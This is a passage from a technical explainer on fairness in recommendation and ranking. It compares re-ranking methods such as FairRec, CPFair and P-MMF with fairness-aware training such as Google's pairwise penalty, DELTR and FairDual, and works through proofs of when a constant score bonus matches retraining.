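How much exposure this guarantees depends on the size of the catalogue. Patro and colleagues used data on 11,172 Google Local customers and 855 New York businesses, with 20 recommendations per customer. An equal share is 261 appearances per business, and the method guarantees that many to at least 835 businesses. On data from the music service Last.fm, with 1,892 users and 17,632 artists, an equal share is two appearances per artist.

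FairRec needs no group labels because it protects each product individually. But it treats every slot as equal, so a product could appear only in last place. It also computes everyone's list together, in time proportional to $mnk$, so it suits a weekly email better than a feed that must respond whenever someone opens an app.

Naghiaei, Rahmani and Deldjoo (2022), in *CPFair*, add protection for groups of users as well. They maximise

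$$\sum_{u}\sum_{i} S_{ui}A_{ui} - \lambda_1\,\mathrm{DCF} - \lambda_2\,\mathrm{DPF}$$

where $S_{ui}$ is a relevance score and $A_{ui}$ is 1 if user $u$ receives item $i$. DCF is the gap in recommendation quality between very active users and the rest, and DPF is the gap in exposure between popular and unpopular items. The groups come from the interaction log, so the method needs no personal data: the most active 5% of users and the most popular 20% of items count as advantaged.

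The fast version of CPFair adds an amount to the scores of unpopular items, subtracts the same amount from popular ones, adjusts for the user's group, and sorts. Its running time grows only with the number of users times the number of candidates per user. However, the formula has no built-in stopping point because DPF is signed, so promoting unpopular items still improves the objective after they have caught up with popular ones. In one experiment on data from the location-sharing service Gowalla, unpopular items overtook popular ones and ended with 51.2% of exposure. The designers have to tune $\lambda_2$ to prevent large overshoots.

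The same bonus rule had very different effects depending on the base model. On data from the review site Epinions, it raised unpopular items' share from 17.2% to 38.9% with one model, but from 0.9% to 1.5% with a neural model called NeuMF. NeuMF's candidate lists may have held few unpopular items, or the gaps between its scores may have been too large for the bonus to overcome. In *A Personalized Framework for Consumer and Producer Group Fairness Optimization*, Rahmani, Naghiaei and Deldjoo (2024) extended the method under the name CP-FairRank and found that the improvement also depends on how the platform defines the groups.

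A live service can't wait to see all of its users before making the first list. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *P-MMF*, handle users as they arrive. Over a block of $T$ visits, they try to maximise

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i\in L_t}\hat{s}(u_t,i) + \lambda\min_p\frac{e_p}{\gamma_p}$$

Here $L_t$ is the list shown at visit $t$, $e_p$ is the number of slots that provider $p$ has received, and $\gamma_p$ is a weight that is based on the size of the provider's catalogue and also caps its slots. Because the formula takes the minimum, only the worst-off provider counts towards fairness.

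P-MMF gives each provider a penalty and subtracts it from the scores of that provider's items. After each visit, the penalty rises for providers that have had plenty of exposure and falls for those that have had little. In the six-song case, the independent label would enter the list once its penalty was more than 0.05 below the large label's. The lower penalty again acts as a bonus, but one that changes with the exposure delivered so far. This is similar to, but simpler than, the controllers that platforms can use to hold a goal steady over time.

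Xu and colleagues prove, under assumptions about how users arrive, that the method's average shortfall against a planner who knew all the visits in advance is bounded. Because the method stores one number per provider, it took about 20 to 40 milliseconds per visit on an ordinary processor and hardly slowed down as the catalogue grew to 200,000 items. It requires data on who supplies each item but not on anyone's gender or other personal attributes. In tests on four datasets, it gave the worst-off provider more exposure than rival methods did at the same NDCG. However, that NDCG was calculated from the base model's own scores, so the tests don't show how real users would have responded.

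### When the scores are wrong

A model is well calibrated if users play about 40% of the songs it scores at 0.40. Many models rank items well without being calibrated, since sorting requires only the right order, but a re-ranking layer often relies on the scores themselves.

The table shows the independent label's share of exposure in the six-song case under three rules, first with the original scores and then with two kinds of error.

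| Rule | Original scores | All scores halved | Only the independent label's scores halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve one slot in four | 16.8% | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| Add 0.07 to the label's scores | 16.8% | 19.5% | 0% |
| Make exposure proportional to relevance | 25% | 25% | 14.3% |

Halving every score leaves the songs' ranking by score unchanged but doubles the bonus relative to the gaps between scores, so B1 moves up to third. MMR, xQuAD and CPFair are also sensitive to the scale of the scores, so an engineer has to retune them when it changes or train a small adapter to do so. P-MMF's prices can partly compensate because they keep adjusting until exposure responds, but $\lambda$ limits how much they can adjust.

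An error against one group is more serious. If the model scores a label's items too low, the bonus is too small to have any effect. The proportional rule still gives the label some exposure, but it bases the label's fair share on those low scores. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) offers a partial remedy with a linear program that uses probabilities of merit instead of a single score. The platform then has to estimate those probabilities, which is a harder calibration problem.

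Quotas, including FA\*IR, LinkedIn's rule and FairRec's guaranteed copies, protect exposure against both kinds of error. They don't protect against errors within a group, which can give the reserved slot to the wrong song, and they don't measure how much relevance is actually lost by reserving the slot. According to the model's scores, putting B1 in fourth place loses 0.022 of relevance. If listeners would actually play B1 50% of the time, replacing A4 with it gains 0.022, and if they would play it 20% of the time, the replacement loses 0.108. The service has to show B1 and count the plays to find out how often listeners would play it.

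## Training the goal into the ranking model

If the base model underrates B1, the independent label's better song, a re-ranking layer uses the low score, but retraining might produce a more accurate one. Retraining might also push the score above the rate at which listeners play the song, because the penalty for low exposure outweighs the extra prediction error. Either increase in the score gives the label more exposure, but listeners benefit only if the new score is more accurate.

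### A penalty in the loss

The simplest joint objective adds a weighted penalty to the prediction loss. Suppose listeners play B1 40% of the time, and the penalty is the squared gap between its score $s$ and 0.525, the average score of the large label's songs. If all the other scores stay fixed, training minimises

$$(s-0.40)^2+\lambda\,(s-0.525)^2$$

The best score is then a weighted average, $(0.40+0.525\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$.

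| Weight λ | B1's score | B1's slot | Independent label's exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | none | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.442 | none | 0% |
| 1 | 0.463 | 4 | 16.8% |
| 3 | 0.494 | 4 | 16.8% |
| 5 | 0.504 | 3 | 19.5% |

The weight λ controls how far the score moves from the best prediction, but exposure changes only in jumps. Exposure is zero until λ passes 0.67, then 16.8% until λ passes 4, and it never exceeds 19.5% because the score can't rise above 0.525. An engineer can't work out these thresholds without the rival songs' scores, which in a real model differ for every listener and shift during training.

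### Google's pairwise penalty

*Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons* (Beutel, Chen et al., 2019) reports the best-documented production test of such a penalty. The paper examines whether a large recommender at Google under-ranked one group's items, placing them too low even when users wanted them.

Their measure, pairwise accuracy, is the chance that the model scores a clicked item above an unclicked one from the same set of candidates. A model satisfies pairwise fairness if this chance is the same for both groups:

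$$P(\hat{s}_j>\hat{s}_{j'}\mid y_j>y_{j'},\,g_j=0,\,z_j=z)=P(\hat{s}_j>\hat{s}_{j'}\mid y_j>y_{j'},\,g_j=1,\,z_j=z)$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, $g$ is the item's group, and $z$ is the user's engagement after the click, such as time spent. Conditioning on $z$ limits the comparison to clicks of similar value, so that clickbait doesn't count as much as an item the user spent an hour on.

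The overall figure can hide a bias between groups. Suppose one user clicks A1 when the order is A2, A3, B1, A1, B2, B3, and another clicks B1 when the order is A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3. Each clicked item ranks above two of the other five. But A1 ranks above two of the three items from the other group, while B1 ranks above none. Beutel and colleagues therefore calculate inter-group accuracy, which counts only pairs from different groups, separately from intra-group accuracy, which counts pairs within a group.

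Ordinary interaction logs are a poor source for these figures, because users can click only what the old model showed them and tend to click whatever came first. For a small share of requests, Google therefore picked two of the retrieved candidates at random and showed them in slots two and three, in random order. When a user clicked one of the two, Google recorded the pair. It used half of the recorded pairs for training and half for evaluation.

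The training objective adds a correlation to the usual loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\sum L(\theta)+\big|\mathrm{Corr}(A,B)\big|$$

$$A=(\hat{s}_j-\hat{s}_{j'})(y_j-y_{j'}),\qquad B=(g_j-g_{j'})(y_j-y_{j'})$$

$A$ is the margin by which the model scores the clicked item above the other one. It is negative if the model ranks them in the wrong order. For pairs from different groups, $B$ is 1 if the clicked item belongs to group 1 and −1 if it belongs to group 0. If the margins tend to be smaller for one group's clicked items, $A$ and $B$ are correlated and the loss rises. The published formula gives the correlation a fixed weight of one, so the correlation's influence depends on the scale of the prediction loss.

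A correlation of zero doesn't guarantee equal accuracy. Suppose the margins are −0.1, −0.1 and 0.5 for three clicks on one group's items, and 0.1 each for three clicks on the other's. Both averages are 0.1, so the penalty is zero, but the model orders only one of the first group's three pairs correctly and all three of the second group's. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't provably achieve pairwise fairness, and justify it by its results.

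They tested it on an unnamed subgroup that made up about 0.2% of items. The table gives the advantage in pairwise accuracy of all other items over the subgroup, so 35.6% means that accuracy was 1.356 times as high for the other items.

| Pairs compared | Original model | Model with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| From different groups | 35.6% | 2.6% |
| All pairs | 8.3% | 2.5% |
| From the same group | 14.9% | 16.7% |

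The penalty covered only pairs from different groups, so the lack of improvement within groups is unsurprising. Part of the gap closed because accuracy fell for the other items, though only to about its level in same-group comparisons. Google withheld the absolute figures, so readers can't tell how accurate either model was.

In most live experiments, overall engagement didn't change. This is weak evidence that the method does little harm to engagement, because a change affecting 0.2% of items would be hard to detect in the total. A platform that wanted to help half of its sellers might see a much larger effect.

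Google couldn't use re-ranking here because it knew the group of only a small percentage of items. Training needs group labels only for the random pairs, and the trained model can score any item without a label. This is probably the strongest practical reason in the experiment for changing the model.

The improvement did make the model less well calibrated. When users saw a subgroup item next to another item, they usually preferred the other one, and the original model's rankings matched those preferences fairly closely. The penalised model ranked subgroup items first more often than users chose them, so a later re-ranking rule that treats its scores as probabilities will overestimate the subgroup's relevance. Calibration and pairwise fairness can conflict when a model has too little information to distinguish items within a group. Suppose users click 10% of one group's items and 8% of the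 other's, and the model gives every item in a group the same score. Scores of 0.10 and 0.08 are perfectly calibrated, but they put every item of the less popular group below every item of the other, including the ones users want.

### Why sorting blocks training

Beutel and colleagues' penalty compares scores, whereas a penalty on exposure depends on positions. This dependence is a problem because training relies on gradients. A gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each showing how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly.

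If B1's score rises from 0.40 to 0.41, the song is still fifth and its exposure is still zero, so the slope is zero. When the score passes 0.45, exposure jumps to 0.431, and the slope is undefined at the jump. The slope therefore gives training no indication that a large enough increase in the score would raise exposure.

An item's rank is one plus the number of items that score higher. Soft ranking replaces each of these yes-or-no comparisons with a smooth curve. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *A Multi-objective Optimization Framework for Multi-stakeholder Fairness-aware Recommendation*, use a version of

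$$\tilde{r}_i=1+\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{1}{1+\exp\big((\hat{s}_i-\hat{s}_j)/\tau\big)}$$

where the temperature $\tau$ sets the amount of smoothing. With $\tau=0.05$, B1's soft rank is 4.67, and raising its score to 0.41 improves this to 4.57, so there is now a slope to follow. With $\tau=0.005$, the soft rank is almost exactly 5 in both cases and the slope nearly vanishes. With $\tau=0.5$, all six songs have soft ranks between 3.1 and 4.0, which is far from the real order.

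Comparing every pair is also slow, since 500 candidates form about 125,000 pairs. Xia, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multi-objective Ranking Ensemble in Recommender System*, use a different soft ranking whose running time grows with $n\log n$, or about 4,500 steps for 500 items, ignoring constant factors. The Chinese video platform Kuaishou has fully deployed their model in its live-shopping recommender, where it increased purchases by 2.6%. This is good evidence that soft ranking is practical on a large platform. It doesn't show whether small sellers would benefit, because the model balances purchases against responses such as follows and comments.

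### Treating the ranking as a lottery

A model can also avoid the jumps by assigning probabilities to positions. Zehlike, Diehn and Castillo (2018), in *Reducing Disparate Exposure in Ranking*, do this in a method called DELTR, which considers only the chance that each item comes first. This chance is $e^{\hat{s}_i}$ divided by the sum of the same quantity over all candidates. The loss is

$$L+\gamma\,\max\big(0,\;\mathrm{Exp}(G_0)-\mathrm{Exp}(G_1)\big)^2$$

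where $G_1$ is the protected group and $\mathrm{Exp}$ is the average chance of coming first. The penalty is one-sided, so it stops once the protected group has caught up.

In the six-song case, the average chance is 0.176 for the large label's songs and 0.148 for the independent label's, so the squared gap is only 0.0008, even though the independent label gets no exposure in the sorted list. Penalties this small need very large weights, and Zehlike and colleagues used values of $\gamma$ from 3,000 to 50 million across their experiments. They started from the ratio between the sizes of the two terms, which depends on the number of items and other factors, but say they have no systematic way to set $\gamma$.

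DELTR can still correct a model that has learned from biased data. In one test, the researchers altered lists of experts so that women always ranked below equally expert men. A larger $\gamma$ improved both women's exposure and the share of real experts in the top ten.

Singh and Joachims (2019), in *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking*, work with the whole list. Their system draws the first item at random with the same probabilities as DELTR, then draws the second from the remaining items, and so on. Each list still changes abruptly, but its probability changes smoothly with the scores. For any measure $\Delta$ of a list $r$, the gradient of the average is

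$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta(r)]=\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(r)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(r)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta(r)$ is the probability of drawing $r$. In practice, the trainer draws some lists, calculates each one's NDCG and exposure exactly, and makes the lists that do better than average more likely. Sampling makes the gradient noisy, but the method works with almost any measure of a ranking.

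The objective is to maximise $U-\lambda D$, where $U$ is average NDCG and $D$ measures unfairness between groups:

$$D=\max\left(0,\;\frac{\mathrm{Exp}(G_i)}{M_i}-\frac{\mathrm{Exp}(G_j)}{M_j}\right)$$

Here $\mathrm{Exp}$ is average exposure per item, $M$ is average relevance, and $G_i$ is the group with the higher relevance. In the six-song case, $D$ is 1.22 for the list sorted by score and 0.40 for the list with B1 in fourth place. The formula only prevents the more relevant group from getting more than its proportional share of exposure. It doesn't require exact proportionality, which is sometimes impossible.

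Singh and Joachims tested whether training could deal with a faulty input. They created 100 searches with ten candidates each, where a candidate's relevance was roughly the sum of two numbers. For the minority group, they replaced the second number with zero in the model's input data. With a small λ, the model relied on both numbers equally. As λ grew, it relied more on the intact one. A re-ranking method that treated a standard model's estimates as accurate made the results less fair.

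This method requires reliable relevance labels for training, but most platforms have only clicks. *Policy-Gradient Training of Fair and Unbiased Ranking Functions* (Yadav, Du and Joachims, 2019) extends the method to clicks by correcting both the relevance term and the fairness term for the positions in which users saw the items.

### Setting a limit instead of a weight

A platform may prefer to state the largest gap it will accept, $\delta$, and have training find the weight. The standard method introduces a multiplier $\mu$:

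$$\max_\theta\;\min_{\mu\ge 0}\;U(\theta)-\mu\,\big(D(\theta)-\delta\big)$$

Training alternates between improving the model with the current multiplier and adjusting the multiplier. If the gap is 0.30, the limit is 0.10 and the adjustment rate is 0.5, the multiplier rises by 0.5 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.10. It falls when the gap is below the limit, but never below zero. *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression*, by Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues, shows that existing methods of this kind can also enforce pairwise fairness constraints.

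Multipliers can also act as weights on the training examples. FairDual, by Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Jensen Gap for Max-Min Group Fairness Optimization in Recommendation*, starts from a limit on the loss of the worst-off group and turns it into

$$\min_\theta\;-\sum_u\sum_g(1-\mu_g)\sum_{i\in g}c_{ui}\log\hat{c}_{ui}$$

where $c_{ui}$ is 1 if user $u$ clicked or bought item $i$, and $\hat{c}_{ui}$ is the prediction. Unlike an ordinary multiplier, $\mu_g$ can be negative. A group with $\mu_g=-0.5$ counts 1.5 times as much as usual, so the model works harder to predict who will want its items. The platform's setting λ limits how much extra weight groups can receive. After each batch of examples, the method estimates the ranking scores each group would get and adjusts the multipliers, much as P-MMF adjusts its penalties at serving time.

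Any goal based on the worst-off group is hard to train in batches. Suppose two groups have losses of 1 and 3 in one batch, and 3 and 1 in the next. Both groups average 2 over the two batches. But each batch on its own has a worst-off group with a loss of 3, so training one batch at a time keeps correcting an imbalance that doesn't exist overall. In a simulation with 1,000 users and 1,000 items, the resulting error grew with smaller batches and more groups. FairDual reduces this error by carrying information forward from earlier batches.

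On a news dataset, raising λ from 0 to 5 improved both accuracy and the position of the worst-off groups, but higher values reduced accuracy. The researchers attribute the early gain to weaker popularity bias. *Promoting Two-sided Fairness with Adaptive Weights for Providers and Customers in Recommendation* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) applies reweighting to both sides of the market. Its method, Ada2Fair, multiplies each interaction's loss by a weight that it adjusts during training to help niche providers and inactive customers.

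Reweighting fits easily into existing training code because the loss keeps its usual form. But in FairDual's formula, an item that nobody has clicked contributes nothing to the loss, whatever its weight. A new seller would still need some exposure from another source before reweighting could help.

### When goals conflict

Each goal has its own gradient, and a training step that helps one goal can harm another. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradient is $(5,1)$ for the prediction loss and $(-1,1)$ for the goal's loss. Training moves the parameters against the gradient. Lowering the second parameter reduces both losses, but lowering the first reduces the prediction loss and increases the goal's loss. The table shows the approximate effect of one step of size 0.01.

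| Weight on prediction | Weight on the goal | Combined gradient | Change in prediction loss | Change in goal's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (5, 1) | −0.26 | +0.04 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | (2, 1) | −0.11 | +0.01 |
| 1/6 | 5/6 | (0, 1) | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0 | 1 | (−1, 1) | +0.04 | −0.02 |

With equal weights, the goal still loses ground because the prediction loss has a much larger gradient. Wu and colleagues' method, Multi-FR, recalculates the weights during training by solving

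$$\min_{\alpha}\Big\|\sum_i\alpha_i\nabla L_i\Big\|^2\qquad\text{with }\alpha_i\ge 0,\ \sum_i\alpha_i=1$$

In this example the solution is one-sixth and five-sixths, and both losses fall. The method can handle several goals at once. Wu and colleagues combine accuracy with two fairness goals. One is equal recommendation quality across users' genders and age groups, and the other is target levels of exposure for items grouped by popularity and genre. For users, the loss is the average squared difference in NDCG between groups, taken at every depth of the list. For items, it is the squared distance between each group's exposure and its target.

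If the smallest combined gradient is zero, no small step can improve every goal, and the model is at a Pareto-stationary point. Every point on the Pareto frontier is Pareto-stationary, but points off the frontier can be too. Wu and colleagues claim to guarantee Pareto optimality, but the guarantee holds only under further assumptions.

To balance the goals, Multi-FR generates several solutions and picks one with a "least misery" rule, which favours the solution whose worst-served goal does best. Engineers therefore avoid a long search for weights, but they have to replace the rule if one goal should take priority over another.

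### From the training run to the served list

All of these methods require retraining the model when the goal changes, even if the change is only to the definition of a "small provider". An engineer who wants to try every combination of five weights for each of two goals must train 25 models, whereas with a re-ranking layer they can try 25 settings without any training. Results can also vary between training runs, so Beutel and colleagues reported on a model chosen at random from several test models.

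The weight doesn't specify an exposure level either. Singh and Joachims write their problem with a limit $\delta$, but in practice they choose λ, train the model, and only then calculate the gap it achieves. A multiplier removes this guesswork, but it enforces the limit on the quantity measured during training, which may not be the exposure providers receive.

With soft ranking, for example, B1's soft rank of 4.67 corresponds to a position weight of 0.40. A penalty without a cut-off at four slots would count that much exposure for the independent label, even though listeners see none of its songs. DELTR's focus on first place may cause a similar mismatch. DELTR increased exposure in Zehlike and colleagues' own tests but had little effect on Singh and Joachims's measure, which covers the whole list.

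On Yahoo search data, Singh and Joachims measured almost the same disparity on new searches as in training. That is encouraging, but both sets of searches came from the same source and the system ranked them the same way. On a live platform, retrieval may leave out the items the goal should help, and filters may remove them afterwards. Beutel and colleagues explicitly assume that retrieval is fair.

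A platform can also lose the effect of this training if the model was trained to draw lists at random but the platform sorts by score instead. If two job candidates have scores of 0.89 and 0.88, random drawing puts each first about half the time, while sorting always puts the candidate with 0.89 first.

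## Working out when re-ranking loses nothing

Joint training takes more work than adding a re-ranking layer, so a platform needs some reason to expect better lists from it. When the goal is a minimum level of exposure for a group, joint training may not produce better lists. If the base model's scores are the true chances that users will play each song, adding the right constant to the group's scores gives the most relevance that any method can achieve at that level of exposure. The re-ranked list is still less relevant than the original, but joint training would lose at least as much relevance.

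### The best rule for a minimum level of exposure

Suppose a platform wants to show the most relevant lists it can while giving a group of songs $G$ an average exposure of at least $E$. It may choose each list by lottery, as in Singh and Joachims's method. Let $p_i$ be the true chance that the user plays song $i$, and let $g_i$ be 1 for songs in $G$ and 0 for the rest.

With no minimum, the best list is the one sorted by $p_i$, because swapping any two songs that are out of order raises the total. Now suppose the platform also values each unit of the group's exposure at a price $\mu$. The quantity to maximise becomes

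$$\sum_k w(k)\,p_{\pi_k}+\mu\sum_k w(k)\,g_{\pi_k}=\sum_k w(k)\,\big(p_{\pi_k}+\mu\,g_{\pi_k}\big)$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary ranking problem with adjusted scores, so sorting by $p_i+\mu g_i$ gives the best list. Accounting for exposure therefore means adding the same bonus, $\mu$, to the score of every item in the group.

The platform then sets $\mu$ so that the group gets exactly $E$. As $\mu$ varies, exposure changes only when two songs tie, so often no single list gives $E$. At a tie, both orders have the same adjusted total, so the platform can choose between them at random, with the probability that makes the average exposure $E$.

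No other method that meets the minimum can have more relevance than this lottery. Such a method can't have a higher adjusted total, because the sorted lists already have the highest one. The bonus makes up at least $\mu E$ of the other method's total and exactly $\mu E$ of the lottery's, so subtracting the bonus leaves the other method with no more relevance than the lottery.

In the six-song case, the first tie comes at a bonus of 0.05, which lifts B1 from 0.40 to A4's 0.45. Larger bonuses produce further ties.

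| Bonus at the tie | List just above the tie | Independent label's exposure | Relevance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | A1, A2, A3, B1 | 16.8% | 1.5% |
| 0.10 | A1, A2, B1, A3 | 19.5% | 2.0% |
| 0.15 | A1, B1, A2, A3 | 24.6% | 3.5% |
| 0.20 | B1, A1, A2, B2 | 55.9% | 15.0% |

The service can reach any share between two rows by mixing their lists. A 10% share falls between the original list and the first row, which is why the earlier example showed B1 about 60% of the time. The label then gets 0.256 units of exposure, and each unit lowers relevance by 0.05, for a total loss of 0.013, or 0.9%. Kletti, Renders and Loiseau (2022) show in *Introducing the Expohedron for Efficient Pareto-optimal Fairness-Utility Amortizations in Repeated Rankings* that any achievable set of exposures for $n$ separate items can be reached by mixing at most $n$ rankings. Two rankings are enough to meet a single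 group's minimum.

The constant is easy to find because the group's exposure never falls as the bonus rises. A platform can search for it, or use one of the controllers in *Towards Efficient Pareto-optimal Utility-Fairness between Groups in Repeated Rankings*, which adjust the bonus each time a query repeats.

If the goal concerns total exposure across all users, the same bonus should apply to everyone. Listeners who care little for independent music then keep their original lists, as in the earlier comparison with a quota, and the label gets its exposure in the lists that lose the least relevance.

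A constant bonus is no longer enough if every list has to meet the minimum by itself. Suppose each list must give the independent label at least 30% of exposure. The best such list is A1, A2, B1, B2, which loses 8.2% of relevance, compared with 5.4% for a lottery that only averages 30%. No bonus produces this list, because any bonus large enough to bring in B2 also moves B1 to the top. A re-ranking layer can still find the list by searching, so a strict minimum rules out the constant bonus but gives retraining no advantage.

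### Other goals, and what joint training could add

The same argument applies to several groups, with one constant for each. *Explainable Disparity Compensation for Efficient Fair Ranking* (2023) uses such constants as bonus points in school admissions. A disabled student from a low-income family receives both bonuses, and the school can publish the amounts in advance. The paper allows only positive bonuses, since applicants might see a negative one as a penalty. With two groups, this restriction doesn't affect the ranking, because adding 0.05 to one group's scores gives the same order as subtracting 0.05 from the other's. When an institution doesn't publish its bonuses, outsiders may try to work them out from the results. *Explaining Rankings with Hidden Group Bonuses* (2026) addresses this problem.

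Some goals need a different correction. Singh and Joachims also consider a constraint on each group's expected clicks, which are exposure multiplied by relevance. Giving clicks a weight in the same way multiplies each song's score by a factor for its group instead of adding a constant. A song at 0.40 then gains twice as much as one at 0.20 in the same group.

If the scores are true, a jointly trained model with the same information about the user and the songs can't improve on any of these results. Regardless of how the platform trains it, the model shows each user a list or a lottery over lists, and these are among the rivals in the proof. It can do equally well, for example by learning a score of 0.46 for B1, which gives the same list as the bonus. But 0.46 is no longer the chance that the user plays B1, so other parts of the system can't use the score as a probability.

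Singh and Joachims acknowledge that they assume the true relevances are known, while real systems must estimate them. Most of the theory about how much those estimates matter comes from a simpler problem, where a model makes yes-or-no decisions.

### The same result for yes-or-no decisions

A bank might approve a loan if the applicant's estimated chance of repaying is above 0.50. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 for one group is the same as adding 0.05 to that group's scores. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) proves that if a court must detain the same proportion of defendants from each group, the best rule is a separate risk-score threshold for each group.

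Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proved a more general version in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Their main goal is equalised odds, which for a bank means that the share of good borrowers it approves is the same in every group, and so is the share of would-be defaulters it approves. They show that the best classifier meeting this goal needs only the applicant's group and the Bayes optimal regressor, which is the true probability of repayment given everything the bank knows about the applicant.

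The proof starts with any fair classifier and replaces each applicant's file with that of a random person who has the same true score and belongs to the same group. The classifier then judges the new file. Within a group, the file contains no information about repayment beyond the score, so the swap leaves the approval rates for good borrowers and defaulters unchanged. The new rule is therefore as fair and accurate as the old one, but it depends only on score and group. The argument works for any goal that depends only on groups, outcomes and decisions.

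As with rankings, the rule may have to make some decisions at random. Equalised odds can require the bank to approve everyone above 0.70 and decide at random for applicants between 0.50 and 0.70. Equal opportunity, a weaker goal that covers only good borrowers, needs just one fixed threshold per group.

Hardt and colleagues also bound the damage from imperfect scores. If $\hat R$ is the model's score and $R^*$ the true one, adjusting $\hat R$ can give a fair classifier whose loss satisfies

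$$\text{loss}\;\le\;\text{loss of the best fair classifier}+2\sqrt2\;d_K(\hat R,R^*)$$

Among good borrowers in one group, the two scores may put different shares above a given threshold. $d_K$ is the largest such difference across all thresholds and all combinations of group and outcome. If $d_K$ is 0.02, the adjusted classifier makes at most 5.7 more mistakes per hundred decisions than the best fair one. Because the formula uses the largest difference in any group, a model that is excellent for 99% of applicants can still get a poor guarantee if the other 1% form their own group and their scores are far off.

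*Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) extends this work from complete equality to any compromise between the decision-maker's interests and fairness. It covers many definitions of fairness, including ones that consider only the worst-off group. The Pareto frontier always consists of group-specific thresholds on the true probability, and its position doesn't depend on whether engineers change the data, the training or the output. In one example, a model trained for fairness learned separate thresholds for each group without being given group membership.

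They also found that some definitions require an upper limit, so that the best rule prefers people with a lower chance of success. This can happen when the goal is for approved applicants in both groups to repay at the same rate, since approving worse applicants in the stronger group is one way to close the gap. A recommender would do the equivalent by showing the large label's weaker songs to equalise play rates. Few platforms would want this, and a constant bonus can't do it because it never changes the order within a group.

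### When the base model discards information

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) describes cases in which correcting a finished model fails badly. The following example adapts one of them to a bank, with invented numbers. Half of all applicants would repay. Group 1 contains 90% of those who would repay and 10% of those who would default. Having a steady job is a slightly weaker signal of repayment than being in Group 1. In both groups, 80% of those who would repay have a steady job, compared with 20% of those who would default.

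A model trained only to make as few mistakes as possible will approve everyone in group 1 and reject everyone else. It is wrong 10% of the time, and taking jobs into account can't lower that figure. If the bank then requires equalised odds and corrects the model's answers, the only fair correction is to treat everyone alike, because the answers contain nothing except group membership. That is wrong half the time. A model trained with the fairness requirement would instead approve people with steady jobs, which is fair and wrong only 20% of the time.

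The correction fails because the model passed on a yes or no instead of a probability. These are the true chances of repayment:

| Group | Steady job | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.973 |
| 1 | No | 0.692 |
| 0 | Yes | 0.308 |
| 0 | No | 0.027 |

With these scores, a threshold of 0.8 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 0 approves exactly the people with steady jobs. The correction then matches joint training, as it must under Hardt and colleagues' theorem.

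The second counterexample is more worrying for recommenders. Suppose the model does predict probabilities but can use only one input. Training selects group membership, the stronger signal, so everyone in a group gets the same score, and the average squared error is 0.09. The best fair correction again gives everyone the same score, with an error of 0.25, while a model trained to be fair would use the steady job and have an error of 0.16. This time no threshold can help, because the scores contain no information about the job.

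Real models can use more than one input, but their capacity is still limited. A recommender with short embeddings might learn that independent songs get fewer plays on average but learn little about which ones a given listener would like. Woodworth and colleagues conclude that in general the training has to include the fairness goal. They also prove that finding the best fair yes-or-no classifier is computationally hard. Their own method combines both approaches by training with an approximate fairness constraint and then correcting the result on fresh data.

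Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, compared the error rates that the two approaches can reach for equalised odds. They found that joint training can reach every combination of error rates that correcting yes-or-no answers can, and sometimes others. The correction has to treat people alike if they belong to the same group and got the same first answer, even if their files differ. Joint training doesn't have this restriction, so it never does worse and may do better.

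Tang and Zhang explain that their result complements Hardt and colleagues' theorem, although the two seem to conflict. Their result applies to a final yes-or-no decision, whereas the earlier theorem applies to the full score. A re-ranking layer normally receives full scores, so the earlier theorem is the closer match. Tang and Zhang's result would apply if a platform's layer received only the final order, or only a label such as "relevant".

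Tang and Zhang also show that a fixed rule usually can't achieve equalised odds exactly, while a randomised one can under mild assumptions. This applies to both re-ranking and retraining, so a jointly trained model may also need randomisation.

### FRAPPÉ: a correction equal to retraining

The results so far depend on good scores. In *FRAPPÉ*, Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2024) found a case in which retraining a model and correcting its output are equivalent even if the model is poor. Their theorem covers generalised linear models, such as linear and logistic regression, which multiply each input by a learned weight, add up the results and may pass the sum through a fixed curve.

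For these models, the average prediction loss on the training data has the form

$$\bar L(\theta)=F(\theta)-\theta^\top\bar G$$

apart from terms that don't depend on the weights $\theta$. $F$ is a strictly convex function, meaning that it is bowl-shaped, and $\bar G$ is an average computed from the data. Joint training minimises $\bar L(\theta)+\lambda L_{\text{fair}}(\theta)$, where the penalty $L_{\text{fair}}$ can be anything.

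The alternative is to train the model normally, which gives weights $\theta_0$, and then look for new weights that reduce the penalty without moving far from $\theta_0$:

$$\min_\theta\;D_F(\theta,\theta_0)+\lambda L_{\text{fair}}(\theta)$$

$$D_F(\theta,\theta_0)=F(\theta)-F(\theta_0)-\nabla F(\theta_0)^\top(\theta-\theta_0)$$

$D_F$ is a measure of distance called the Bregman divergence. In linear regression it equals the average squared difference between the two models' predictions.

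The proof takes two steps. Ordinary training ends at the bottom of the bowl, where the gradient of $\bar L$ is zero, so $\nabla F(\theta_0)=\bar G$. Substituting this into the distance gives

$$D_F(\theta,\theta_0)=\big(F(\theta)-\theta^\top\bar G\big)-\big(F(\theta_0)-\theta_0^\top\bar G\big)=\bar L(\theta)-\bar L(\theta_0)$$

The distance from the base model therefore equals the extra prediction loss. Since $\bar L(\theta_0)$ is fixed, the two objectives differ by a constant, and the same weights minimise both for every $\lambda$ and every penalty.

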